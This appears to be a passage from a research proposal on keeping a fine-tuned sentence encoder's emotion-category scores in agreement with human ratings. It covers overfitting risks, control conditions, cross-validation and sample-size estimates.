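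Overfitting is probably the most serious risk. MPNet has about 109 million weights, and the 100 lines provide only 5,200 average ratings, so the encoder could memorise them. Zhang and Li had 54 times as many rated items and still trained on 275,601 other examples first, partly to prevent overfitting. Training only a small adapter, or a linear transformation of the frozen embeddings, would reduce the risk. The preservation loss would help too, because it covers thousands of unrated lines.

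The task head can also bypass the category scores if it takes the whole embedding as input. The encoder can then satisfy the agreement loss using a few directions of the embedding and store information about emotion in the others, so the scores would not explain the predictions. A head that takes only the 52 scores as input prevents this but makes leakage more likely, so a test should report the accuracy of both kinds of head.

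Finally, the loss could fit the raters' errors. If the reliability ceiling is 0.83, an average correlation of 0.95 on the training lines means the encoder has learned noise. Some of that noise may come from differences between the groups who rated the five sets of categories. Computing r separately within each set would remove those differences, but each correlation would then use only 8 to 11 categories.

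### A test on the public ratings

The rated lines come in five batches of 20, which suits cross-validation. For the losses that use ratings, each run would train the encoder on four batches and test it on the fifth, so that every batch is the test set once. Each run could also leave out one of the five sets of categories, to test whether any improvement extends to categories without ratings. All 100 lines should stay out of the task's training data, unlike in the original study.

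| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | Measures the initial agreement |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Checks that the drop recurs |
| Fine-tuned, label directions removed | Tests a repair without further training |
| Fine-tuned, original centroids | Tests whether the new centroids cause the drop |
| Fine-tuned, head reads the average of all tokens | Tests for a pooling mismatch |
| Low-rank adapters | Tests whether a smaller change is enough |
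| Preservation loss | Tests the version without ratings |
| Agreement loss | Tests the version with ratings |
| Both losses | Tests whether they work together |
| Agreement loss with shuffled ratings | Measures the gain from learning the average profile |
| Average human profile for every line | Shows how well a method can do without reading |

For the third version, the experimenter would estimate the label directions from the training lines only. In the version with shuffled ratings, each training line would get another line's ratings. If the shuffled ratings improve agreement on new lines as much as the real ones do, the encoder has only learned which categories are common.

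Low-rank adapters alone will probably not be enough to preserve agreement with human judgements. In experiments by Kowsar and colleagues, the adapters alone lowered CLIP's average accuracy on other image sets from 82.6% to 74.1% over ten tasks. The full method with preserved concepts kept it at 80.2%.

Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, perhaps five. With five divisions of the data, that makes 25 runs for each version that trains on ratings. The computing time should be manageable, because Lin and Morency estimate that all their experiments took about 20 hours on consumer graphics cards.

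The main result should be a plot of agreement against accuracy, with a separate curve for each version. Nam and colleagues drew similar plots for images and found that higher learning rates and longer training raised accuracy on familiar images but lowered it on unfamiliar ones. A loss might therefore seem to protect agreement only because the encoder learned less. Varying the learning rate and the number of passes for every version, including ordinary fine-tuning, would make it possible to compare versions at equal accuracy. If a loss succeeds, the encoder trained with it would be as accurate as one trained by ordinary fine-tuning and agree with people at least as well as the frozen encoder does.

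### How many rated lines the test needs

Comparing two versions on the same lines requires approximately

lines = 7.85 × (SD / difference)²

SD is the standard deviation, over lines, of the difference in correlation between the two versions. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For SenteCon's drop in the ten published lines, the SD is 0.23, but an estimate from ten lines is imprecise, and the true value could be as high as 0.42.

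| Difference to detect | Lines if SD is 0.23 | Lines if SD is 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (the whole drop) | 13 | 43 |
| 0.09 (half the drop) | 52 | 171 |
| 0.05 | 167 | 554 |

The existing 100 lines should therefore be enough to confirm the drop, and may be enough to detect the effect of a loss term that prevents half of it. They are too few to compare two loss terms that work almost equally well.

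A new test with 170 lines and six raters would need about 53,000 ratings. Three raters would be more efficient. If 0.686 is the reliability of the six raters' average, the reliability of three raters' average is 0.52, and correlations would shrink by about 13%. If the SD stayed the same, compensating for this would take 223 lines but only about 35,000 ratings in total.

These figures are for testing, not training. No one knows how many rated lines an encoder needs to learn 52 categories. One could get a first indication by training on 20, 40, 60 and 80 lines and checking whether agreement on new lines is still rising at 80.

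### What each result would suggest

The versions with the label directions removed, with the original centroids and with a different head each test one explanation for the drop in agreement. If a version restores agreement, that supports its explanation. The result with the original centroids is the hardest to interpret because they have no large component along the label directions, so using them should also help if the cause is a shift along those directions. An improvement with the original centroids therefore supports the explanation that the centroids moved only if removing the label directions does not help.

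Testing whether fine-tuning erased content would also require training a predictor on people's ratings. Testing whether it undid earlier similarity training would require repeating the experiment with the original MPNet. Reporting agreement within categories as well as within lines would show whether fine-tuning only shifted each category's average score.

Some independent evidence suggests that all-mpnet-base-v2 can lose part of its earlier training. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026), fine-tuning this encoder to match concepts with their definitions raised the share of correct definitions among its top ten results from 0.552 to 0.654, but lowered the equivalent figure for paraphrases from 0.704 to 0.656.

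Success with the preservation loss would reveal little about why fine-tuning lowered agreement, because that loss opposes almost any change in the scores. The agreement loss would be more informative if it also improved agreement in categories missing from its training ratings. That would suggest it had corrected something the categories share, such as a label direction, instead of learning each category separately.
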